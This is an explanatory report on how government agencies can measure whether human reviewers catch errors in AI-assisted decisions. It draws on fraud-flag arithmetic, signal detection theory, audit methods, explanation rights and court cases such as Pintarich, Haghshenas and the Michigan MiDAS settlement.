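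Employees need help deciding where to look in long files. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know where the AI tended to go wrong and to compare notes with colleagues. If a tax agency's own tests show that summaries tend to leave out documents near the end of long replies, for instance, it could tell its staff.

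Such tests need to include the employees. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues that agencies should use pilots to study how examiners act on AI outputs as well as how accurate the model is. The Home Office could do this by leaving the faulty summaries in a future pilot and having another official read the full transcript before any decision takes effect. It would then learn how many faulty summaries its caseworkers catch, without exposing asylum seekers to the ones they miss.

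## Measuring whether human review catches errors

Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. (The agency and all its figures are illustrative.)

The model produces 1,600 true flags and 4,900 false ones, so its precision is about 25%. It wrongly flags only one in 20 honest claimants, but honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1, so most of its flags are false.

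Officials need about 2,170 hours to review the 6,500 flags if they spend 20 minutes on each, and about 540 hours if they spend five. The difference is roughly a year's work for one person. If the reviewers clear 90% of the false flags, the agency still takes wrongful action against 490 people. If they clear 30%, the number rises to 3,430. If the longer review accounts for the whole improvement, preventing each wrongful action would take about 33 minutes of extra work, probably less time than the agency would spend on a single appeal.

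The agency would have to find out whether longer reviews have that effect. Managers usually have figures such as the number of cases reviewed and how often staff disagreed with the model, but these don't show how many wrong flags got through.

### What an override rate leaves out

A perfect reviewer at this agency would override 4,900 of the 6,500 flags, or 75%. A manager who saw that figure might well conclude that the staff were too lenient on fraud. If a better model wrongly flagged only one honest claim in 1,000, a perfect reviewer would override just under 6% of its flags. An official who confirms every flag without reading it has an override rate of zero with either model.

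A low rate can therefore mean a good model or an idle reviewer. Even a rate that matches the model's precision is weak evidence that review catches errors, because a reviewer who cleared 75% of the flags at random would act against 1,225 honest claimants and let 1,200 of the flagged frauds through.

Poland's system for profiling unemployed people shows how misleading agreement can be. The software used 24 pieces of information about each person, eight from registration (including age, gender and disability) and the rest from an interview at a computer. People could describe their main obstacle to finding work in their own words, but the clerk had to match the answer to one of 22 options. The software then assigned one of three profiles. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Job centres offered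 people in the third profile very little.

Clerks, who were short of time and wary of their supervisors, rejected the result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

The clerks very probably missed some mistakes. If they had caught every one, the software would have been right more than 99% of the time, which is very unlikely given the other evidence. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Local job centres accepted nearly every result, yet in the government's own evaluation 44% of them called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

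The national figure also hides large local differences. AlgorithmWatch describes areas where the computer in effect made the decision and others where staff treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. A clerk who wanted a different profile could also have chosen another of the 22 options without an override appearing in the statistics.

*How context matters* (2025), a study of how welfare staff oversee automated systems, notes that earlier research focused on the limits of human thinking. It groups the influences on Polish clerks into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A laboratory test of automation bias would not detect the effect of a manager telling staff not to change the profiles.

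### Skill and suspicion

An override rate mixes together how well reviewers can tell fraudulent claims from honest ones and how much suspicion they need before they act. *Signal detection theory* separates the two, starting from the four possible results of reviewing a flag.

| | Reviewer confirms the flag | Reviewer clears the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is fraudulent | Hit | Miss |
| The claim is honest | False alarm | Correct rejection |

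Four formulas follow:

- Hit rate: H = hits / (hits + misses)
- False alarm rate: F = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)
- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A sensitivity of 0 means the reviewer can't tell fraudulent claims from honest ones at all. (In medical statistics, "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate alone.) A reviewer with a negative threshold confirms flags readily, while one with a positive threshold wants more evidence.

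Four imaginary offices, each reviewing the same 6,500 flags, show why the distinction is useful.

| Office | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Honest people wronged | Override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 490 | 70% | 2.6 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 98% | 30% | 1,470 | 53% | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| Hurried | 95% | 70% | 3,430 | 24% | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Random | 30% | 30% | 1,470 | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

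The careful office and the random office have the same override rate, although the careful office is good at telling honest claims from fraudulent ones and the random office does no better than chance. The suspicious office wrongs as many honest people as the random office does, but it needs a different remedy because its staff can already tell the claims apart. If managers told them to require more evidence before confirming a flag, the office could match the careful office's results, which would spare 980 honest people and let 128 more frauds through. The same instruction would not help the random office's staff tell who is honest. They need better files, more training or more time.

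Even the careful office confirms 490 false flags along with 1,440 true ones, so about a quarter of the people it acts against are honest. The share is that high because the model produces three false flags for every true one, which is a good argument for improving the model as well as the review.

The formulas assume that reviewers' suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for fraudulent and honest claims, which is unlikely to be exactly true. They also don't work if a rate is 0% or 100%, so analysts often add half a case to each count. For most agencies, the hit rate and false alarm rate will be enough, and they are much easier to explain to a minister. An agency should calculate both rates separately for any groups it is worried about, which would also reveal selective adherence.

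A bigger difficulty is that all four counts require the agency to know which claimants were honest, but its case system records only what the reviewer decided.

### Finding out who was right

The most useful check is *blind re-review*. The agency draws a random sample of decided cases and gives each one to a second official, who sees neither the first decision nor the model's score. The sample has to include overrides as well as confirmed flags, or the agency will find only one kind of mistake.

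Suppose the careful office re-reviews 200 of its 1,930 confirmed flags and finds that 50 of the claimants were honest. It also re-reviews 200 of its 4,570 overrides and finds seven frauds. Scaling up these results, the office can estimate that it wrongly confirmed about 480 flags and wrongly cleared about 160. These totals give a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which match the true rates. The 400 re-reviews take about 133 hours at 20 minutes each, or 6% of the time spent on the original review.

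The margin of error for a random sample is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found and n is the sample size. If 50 of 200 confirmed flags involve honest claimants, the margin is six percentage points either way, so the true share is probably between 19% and 31%. A sample of 50 would double the margin. The margin depends mainly on the number of cases sampled, not their share of the total, so a small office has to re-review a larger proportion of its work than a big one to get an equally precise estimate.

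The second official can also be wrong, and will tend to repeat the first one's mistake if both read the same incomplete file. The second official should therefore look for new evidence in at least some of the sampled cases, for example by calling the employer.

The agency could extend this exercise slightly to measure the score's influence, by showing the score to a randomly chosen half of the second officials. If officials who see the score confirm 40% of the flags and those who don't see it confirm 30%, the score is changing at least one decision in ten. The agency could then use the fresh evidence to check whether those changes make the decisions better.

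*Planted test cases* have known answers, so the agency can tell whether the reviewer was right. The agency takes closed files in which later evidence proved the claimant honest, changes the identifying details and puts them in the queue with a high fraud score. It does the same with some proven frauds, so that a reviewer can't do well by clearing everyone. Airport security services similarly test their staff by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

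Test cases can also show which mistakes reviewers notice. One file might contain an out-of-date address, another the records of a different person with the same name, and a third a summary that omits the decisive payslip. If reviewers catch nearly all the mistaken identities but few of the omissions, the agency knows to change the screen so that omissions are easier to notice.

Planted test cases are a poor way to rank individual reviewers. A reviewer who would clear 90% of honest claimants in the long run will usually clear between 24 and 30 of 30 planted ones, so chance alone can make an ordinary reviewer look excellent or worrying. Planted cases also test reading better than investigation, because a reviewer who tries to telephone the invented claimant will reach nobody. The agency should tell staff that it uses test cases, without saying which they are, and must make sure that no letter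 or payment goes out on one.

*Random checks of unflagged cases* are necessary because none of this shows what the model missed. The agency's 93,500 unflagged claims include 400 frauds. A random sample of 1,000 would find about four of them, but it could easily find two or seven by chance, and the agency would then estimate that the model had missed 190 or 650. Estimating rare errors accurately takes a large sample, and every honest person in it has to undergo a check.

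The agency can also use these random cases to test reviewers if it mixes them into the queue without marking them, as DWP does with its control group for Universal Credit advances. Suppose reviewers refuse 50 of the 1,000 claims and a fuller investigation finds only four frauds. At least 46 of the refused claims were honest, and the model had not flagged them. The reviewers probably assume that any case sent to them is suspicious.

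*Time logs* are easy to collect, since most case systems already record when an official opens and closes a file. Times for individual files are more useful than averages, because an office that averages 20 minutes may spend 38 minutes on half of its cases and two on the other half. Two minutes on a 40-page file is good evidence that nobody read it, but 30 minutes may mean only that the official left the file open during a break. Managers should use the logs to choose cases for re-review rather than to set a minimum time, which staff would learn to meet by leaving files open.

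*Appeal outcomes by reviewer* are useful because someone outside the original decision has looked at the case, often with new evidence. If the agency assigns cases at random, reviewers should get about the same mix of honest and fraudulent claimants, so a reviewer whose refusals are overturned on appeal far more often than colleagues' deserves a closer look. Without random assignment, the difference may only mean that this reviewer gets harder cases.

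Appeals miss most mistakes if few people appeal. Michigan eventually reversed tens of thousands of fraud findings that people had not appealed. If one in ten of the 490 people wronged by the careful office appeals, the office will learn of 49 cases, spread over perhaps a dozen reviewers. Appeals also cannot reveal an official who wrongly clears fraudsters, because nobody appeals against a payment. In Poland, the profiling law gave unemployed people no way to challenge the computer's decision, though many complained under general administrative law. They would have struggled to identify a mistake anyway, because the legislation named the three profiles but did not explain how the software chose between them, as *Changing social citizenship through information technology* points out.

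An agency with little money should start with blind re-review, which covers real cases and reveals both kinds of error. It should use the time logs it already has to pick additional files. Planted cases become more valuable as the AI output gets better. If one summary in 500 is wrong, a sample of 200 real files will often contain no errors, so the agency can't tell whether its staff would have noticed one.

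### What inspectors have checked

US inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, have begun to audit how agencies manage AI. So far they have mostly examined documents, inventories and governance. An agency needs these before it can test its human reviewers, but they don't show how well the reviewers perform.

The most relevant report is *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, which TIGTA, the IRS's watchdog, published in September 2026. Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that IRS managers and data scientists told TIGTA they had checked the quality of the data behind their AI systems. TIGTA looked for evidence in the impact assessments. It found documents describing numerous testing procedures in one of five cases and no testing documentation in the other four.

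Five cases are too few for a reliable percentage, and the tests may have been run without being documented. But nobody can repeat an undocumented test after the data change or the people who ran it leave, and many of those people have left the IRS. Managers in the research and analytics unit accepted that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not made them a priority. The IRS agreed with TIGTA's recommendation to standardise the checks and said it had already acted on it.

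Data quality is also only the first thing to test. Even if IRS records showed that the income data behind an audit model were complete and up to date, the agency would not know whether an examiner who receives a wrongly flagged return drops it or spends months on it.

TIGTA also found problems with the wider risk management practices for high-impact AI. In response, the IRS said it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems it already uses "as of November 2026", about seven months after OMB's April deadline for the practices. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) likewise reports that the agency has not yet assessed the risks of some uses.

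It is hard to say how many systems such an audit should cover. Cohn puts the number of IRS uses of AI in the hundreds. FedScoop reports that Treasury's public inventory lists 61, up from 49 a year earlier. An inspector general can see the uses the public list leaves out, but a taxpayers' group that wanted to ask how often examiners reject a model's flags might not know the model exists.

Audits of other departments have had similar findings. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer and taking stock of its AI uses, but identified 20 areas for improvement. The Homeland Security audit came out before OMB's current memorandum. MeriTalk reports that auditors found Department of Agriculture officials had put adopting AI ahead of securing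 it, and that the department did not fully meet the governance and cybersecurity requirements for its critical systems.

Agencies are behind on the high-impact practices, but even full compliance would not show whether their reviewers catch errors. OMB requires testing, monitoring and suitable human oversight, but it does not specify a false alarm rate or require blind re-review. An agency could satisfy an auditor with a training certificate for every reviewer and a well-written impact assessment without ever counting the wrong flags its reviewers missed.

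Inspectors general are well placed to do that counting themselves. They can obtain case files that outsiders can't, and they don't depend on the unit that runs the model. An inspector general could re-decide 400 cases with a few weeks of staff time, and would learn more about the human check than from another review of policies.

The IRS can partly measure whether its examiners catch wrongly flagged tax returns, because it has the results of their audits. In an earlier report, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration recommended using those results to monitor and refine the models that select returns. But the results cover only the returns examiners audited, not the ones they dropped. Suppose examiners receive 100 flagged returns, drop 40 and find errors in 30 of the 60 they audit. The IRS then knows that examiners failed to screen out 30 apparently correct returns, but not whether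 the 40 they dropped were also correct. Unless it audits a random sample of the dropped returns, it can't tell whether an examiner has good judgment or is dropping returns to finish faster.

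## Notice, appeal and responsibility for wrong decisions

Even good reviewers approve some wrong flags. The people affected then need to find out what happened, get the decision reviewed again, and have someone take responsibility for the mistake.

### Review before a decision and review on request

Suppose a model wrongly flags 1,000 people (the figures here are invented). If an official reviews each flag before the agency acts and clears 70% of them, 300 people still receive a wrong decision.

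A second agency acts on every flag and offers a review to anyone who asks. If 90% of the 1,000 people wrongly flagged receive the letter, 60% of those understand it well enough to see the mistake, and half of those object, 270 people get a review. Even if the reviewers correct 90% of these cases, 757 wrong decisions stand. Checking flags before acting on them, even with a mediocre check, therefore protects far more people than an excellent review afterwards. The people who don't get a review are also more likely to be ill, to have moved house or to read the language poorly. In Michigan, MiDAS issued fraud findings against people after sending questions to online accounts they no longer opened.

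Review on request costs less because officials look only at disputed cases. It also lets claimants supply facts the agency never had, and the ICO draft requires the reviewer to consider any new evidence they provide. An agency can get much of this information earlier by writing to claimants before it stops their payments, as HMRC now does with Child Benefit.

Reviews on request are also slow. Under the British rules, an organisation has a month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. A claimant who receives £400 a month could lose £1,200 before the answer is due.

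An appeal gives people little protection if the agency collects the disputed money before deciding it. Michigan's unemployment agency agreed in 2017 to delay collection during appeals in fraud cases. But more than 23,000 people later said the agency had wrongly asked them to repay pandemic-era benefits before it settled their protests or appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action* (2025). The proposed settlement of the class action was $55 million.

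### What a claimant needs to know

| What the agency discloses | What the claimant can do with it |
|---|---|
| That it used AI, and at which step | Ask how often the tool is wrong, or argue that no person really decided |
| The main factors behind the output | Notice a wrong address or somebody else's record |
| The evidence for the decision | Answer it, for example with a payslip |
| The reviewer's reasons | Show that the official misread or ignored something |

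The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the second of these in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer a score and explained that it had weighted certain sociodemographic data equally, according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data protection law site. An Austrian court found this inadequate in 2019, but the customer had to go to another court to enforce the judgment. That court asked the Court of Justice what explanation the company had to give.

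According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Datenrecht.ch reports that providing the algorithm or a detailed account of every step is not enough, and that a system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. People have a right to state their view and contest an automated decision, so the explanation has to be good enough for them to do so.

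The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For the fraud score of 87, such an explanation might be "Your score would have been 41 if your employer had reported £600 for March instead of £1,600." A claimant who earned £600 would see at once that the reported figure was wrong. "Your score reflects your income and payment history" would not help, because it is true of every claimant. However, even the specific explanation covers only why the model flagged the claim. The claimant also needs to know what evidence the official relied on to stop the payments.

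It would also help a fraudster. The ruling partly addresses this by requiring a company that claims trade secrets to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. Fraud detection is a harder case because the GDPR separately allows national laws to restrict access to protect tax and social security interests. The same procedure would still suit fraud detection fairly well, since a judge can test a secret model without publishing it.

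The Austrian customer had to request an explanation, but Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires the agency to provide one without being asked. Under the ICO draft, the agency cannot simply repeat a general privacy notice. It should tell the person which factors contributed, whether profiling was involved and whether another organisation's data influenced the outcome, and it must explain how to challenge the decision. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions will follow, but Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that it will not take effect until 2027.

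Article 22C has a serious gap because it covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If the official's four minutes with the file count as meaningful, the claimant loses this right to an explanation, even though the same score started the case and may have decided it. She can still use the ordinary appeal process, but it may not reveal the score. Britain's public register of algorithmic tools listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, according to the ICO. A claimant can learn from an entry that a tool exists, but not that the agency used it on her. The simplest fix would be to send the same notice whenever an AI output helped select or decide a case that was decided against the person.

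### The letter that was not a decision

Human involvement also affects whether a decision exists in law. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An official, Ian Celantano, discussed the debt with both men and then typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters.

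In the resulting letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on time. But Celantano had not read the letter before it went out. He had meant only to let Pintarich pay the tax while the office considered the interest. The office later said it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it waived only a very small part of the interest.

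In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against Pintarich by two to one. The majority read the tax office's letter much as he had, as an offer to settle the whole debt. But they held that the office has not decided to waive interest unless an official has thought the matter through to a conclusion and then expressed it. Celantano, the official, had reached no conclusion about the interest and wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

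The majority's reasoning has some merit. The statute allows a waiver only if the tax office is satisfied that certain conditions apply, and there was no sign that anyone had considered them. The public would also lose a lot of money if every template error bound the government. The two judges accepted that the outcome might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but thought such cases were unlikely to arise often.

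Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the test should be whether an official with the necessary authority, doing his normal job, had done something the world would understand as a decision. On this view, an official who dictates a letter and signs it without checking has still made a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown a letter by pointing to what its official had privately intended. Kerr also noted that some Australian statutes already treat a computer's output as an agency's decision, so the legal concept "cannot be static".

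He doubted that such cases would stay rare, and he was surely right. Agencies have begun to use language models to draft correspondence, so a letter can differ from what the official meant in many more ways. The majority's test also favours whoever has the evidence about the official's state of mind, which is nearly always the agency.

A claimant could use the same test to argue that a debt notice nobody thought about, like some Robodebt notices, is not a decision either. This might hurt the claimant, because the right to appeal often depends on there being a decision. The majority also accepted that its general description of a decision may not fit every issue.

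Pintarich might have done better arguing contract or estoppel, a doctrine that can hold someone to a statement another person has relied on. He tried to add both claims during the appeal, but the court refused because he had not raised them at trial. Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that the High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018. A senior tax official called the refusal to waive the interest "a bad look", which gave an academic article on the case its title, *'It is a bad look'*.

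Kate Chaney, an independent Australian MP, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require federal agencies to explain significant automated decisions and keep people accountable for them, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government is also planning regulation, led by the Attorney-General, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

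### When an officer's decision settles the matter

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, applied for a Canadian work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators. An officer at the embassy in Ankara refused it in March 2022. Haghshenas argued that AI had produced the decision through a program called Chinook, and that the decision could not be considered reasonable until the government explained how the software affected outcomes.

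In *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court of Canada dismissed the case. He accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. The court had to determine whether that decision was reasonable on the record, and the answer would be the same "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". To hold otherwise, he wrote, "would elevate process over substance".

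The result is easy to defend on these facts. The officer had noted that the business plan left out warehouse space and projected profits of over $540,000 in the first year without evidence of any clients. Haghshenas could answer these objections, and details about the software would probably not have helped him. Visa applicants also get little procedural protection in Canada because they have no unqualified right to enter the country. Someone already receiving a benefit should have a stronger claim to fair procedure.

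The case may not have involved AI. Chinook is a Microsoft Excel-based tool that displays applicants' information more conveniently and does not use AI, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024). The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* suggests treating it as decision support. The judge's statement that AI is irrelevant is therefore a weak guide to cases where a model has scored the applicant or summarised the file.

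In such cases, a court that looks only at the officer's reasons can't see what the tool left out, and the applicant may not be able to show it either. In *Ocran* (2022), the immigration department had not kept its Chinook spreadsheets, and they were not in the court record, according to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools*. The court did not decide whether this mattered. *Mehrara* (2024) dealt with how much applicants are entitled to know about the use of such technology. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* sums up the answer as "not much at all".

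Specific reasons like the Ankara officer's used to be good evidence that a person had read the file. A language model can now write them in seconds, so courts should give them less weight unless the agency can show who wrote them and what that person had read.

Haghshenas also complained that the refusal letter had arrived without the officer's notes. The letter gave only the "purpose of your visit" as the reason for doubting that he would leave Canada, while the objections to his business plan were in the notes. The judge saw no problem, because applicants can ask for the file. An applicant who doesn't know this will learn almost nothing about why the officer refused the application.

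The two rulings don't contradict each other, because they come from different countries and answer different questions. But the Australian agency was not bound by its own letter because no official had thought about the interest, while the Canadian software was not scrutinised because an official had made the decision. In both cases, the government held most of the evidence about what the official did. A fairer rule would hold an agency to a favourable letter that someone has reasonably relied on. An agency that defends an adverse decision on the ground that an official made it should have to produce a record of what that official considered.

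### Elish's moral crumple zone

A signature also affects who gets the blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people tend to hold the nearest human operator responsible, even one who had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

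One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had known about clogged filters and kept the reactor running. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed "human error". Even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems, wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

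Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects to stopping there, because that leaves out the people who designed the control room, set the maintenance budget and regulated the plant. The HMRC staff who suspended Child Benefit without checking payroll records were in a similar position, since others had moved that check to the end of the process. The official in *Pintarich* may have been too. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, the system did not let him customise the letter's text or its interest calculation. He could have read the letter, but other people had built those limits into the system.

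Managers can also blame the computer, which protects them just as well as blaming a clerk. When the MiDAS lawsuit ended, the head of Michigan's unemployment agency said that the case had "pointed out the limitations of our existing computer system", according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The agency itself had written the rules that the computer applied.

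### Why the decision still needs a name

Even if Elish is right, a named official should still sign decisions, because that person can explain them and can sometimes correct an obvious mistake after one phone call. The Australian court could establish what had happened to Pintarich's letter because Celantano could testify about what he had typed and what he had not read. In Kentucky, Osorio can sue a detective over his arrest because that detective applied for the warrant. If the only name on a decision is the department's, it is much harder to find out whether anyone considered the case.

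Most of the conflict disappears if explaining a decision and paying for it are separate duties. A sensible division would follow what each party controls:

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Reading the evidence and giving reasons | Explaining the decision, with discipline for dishonesty or serious carelessness |
| Agency | The choice of tool, the threshold, workloads, screens and notices | Correcting the decision and compensating the person, whoever was at fault |
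| Vendor | Whether the software meets its specification, and what the agency learns about known faults | Reimbursing the agency for losses its product caused |

Under this arrangement, the person harmed has to prove only that the decision was wrong, and the agency and its supplier can argue between themselves about the cause. Because the agency has to pay even when an official was careless, it has a reason to fix the conditions that make carelessness likely. Individual liability is still appropriate when an official knowingly ignores contrary evidence or misleads a court. It works poorly for ordinary errors, because few caseworkers could pay and fear of being sued would encourage them to do whatever seems safest for themselves.

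### Who paid for MiDAS

Michigan agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million to settle *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action that claimants had filed in 2015. A few months earlier, the state's Supreme Court had ruled that the claimants could seek damages for an alleged violation of the Michigan constitution, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). The ruling mattered well beyond the case, because a right to due process does little to deter an agency that never has to pay for violating it.

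The agency initially estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that about 3,200 people were in the class that shared the settlement. That is around 8% of the initial estimate, and the settlement averages $6,250 per class member before legal fees.

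Much of the difference comes from a 2019 ruling that limited the class to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, although MiDAS had been making fraud findings since 2013. The judge who approved the settlement congratulated the lawyers on recovering "100 percent" or better for those they could represent, given the Supreme Court's limits. Some people outside the class got refunds because the state reversed tens of thousands of findings, but a refund does not make up for other losses, such as losing a home.

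The legislature had set aside the full $20 million, so no official or software company had to contribute. Claimants pursued SAS, a software company involved in MiDAS, in a separate federal lawsuit. It is hard to hold a vendor liable when the agency wrote the system's rules, because the vendor can argue that the software did what the agency wanted. This defence would be harder for the vendor of a machine-learning model, because the agency does not write the model's rules and may be unable to inspect them. Agencies can settle much of this in the contract by requiring the vendor to disclose error rates and pay for faults it knew about.

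Taxpayers therefore paid for the settlement, which was less than half of the $52 million that MiDAS originally cost. The payments were due in early 2024, about nine years after many of the seizures.

People had to submit a registration form by 5 April 2023 and a claim form by 14 April to get a share of the settlement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023). Like review on request, the compensation scheme reached only people who heard about it, understood it and replied. Yet the mediator had detailed records of how much money the state had seized and how much it had already returned. An agency with such records could calculate what it owes each person and send the payment without waiting for a form.
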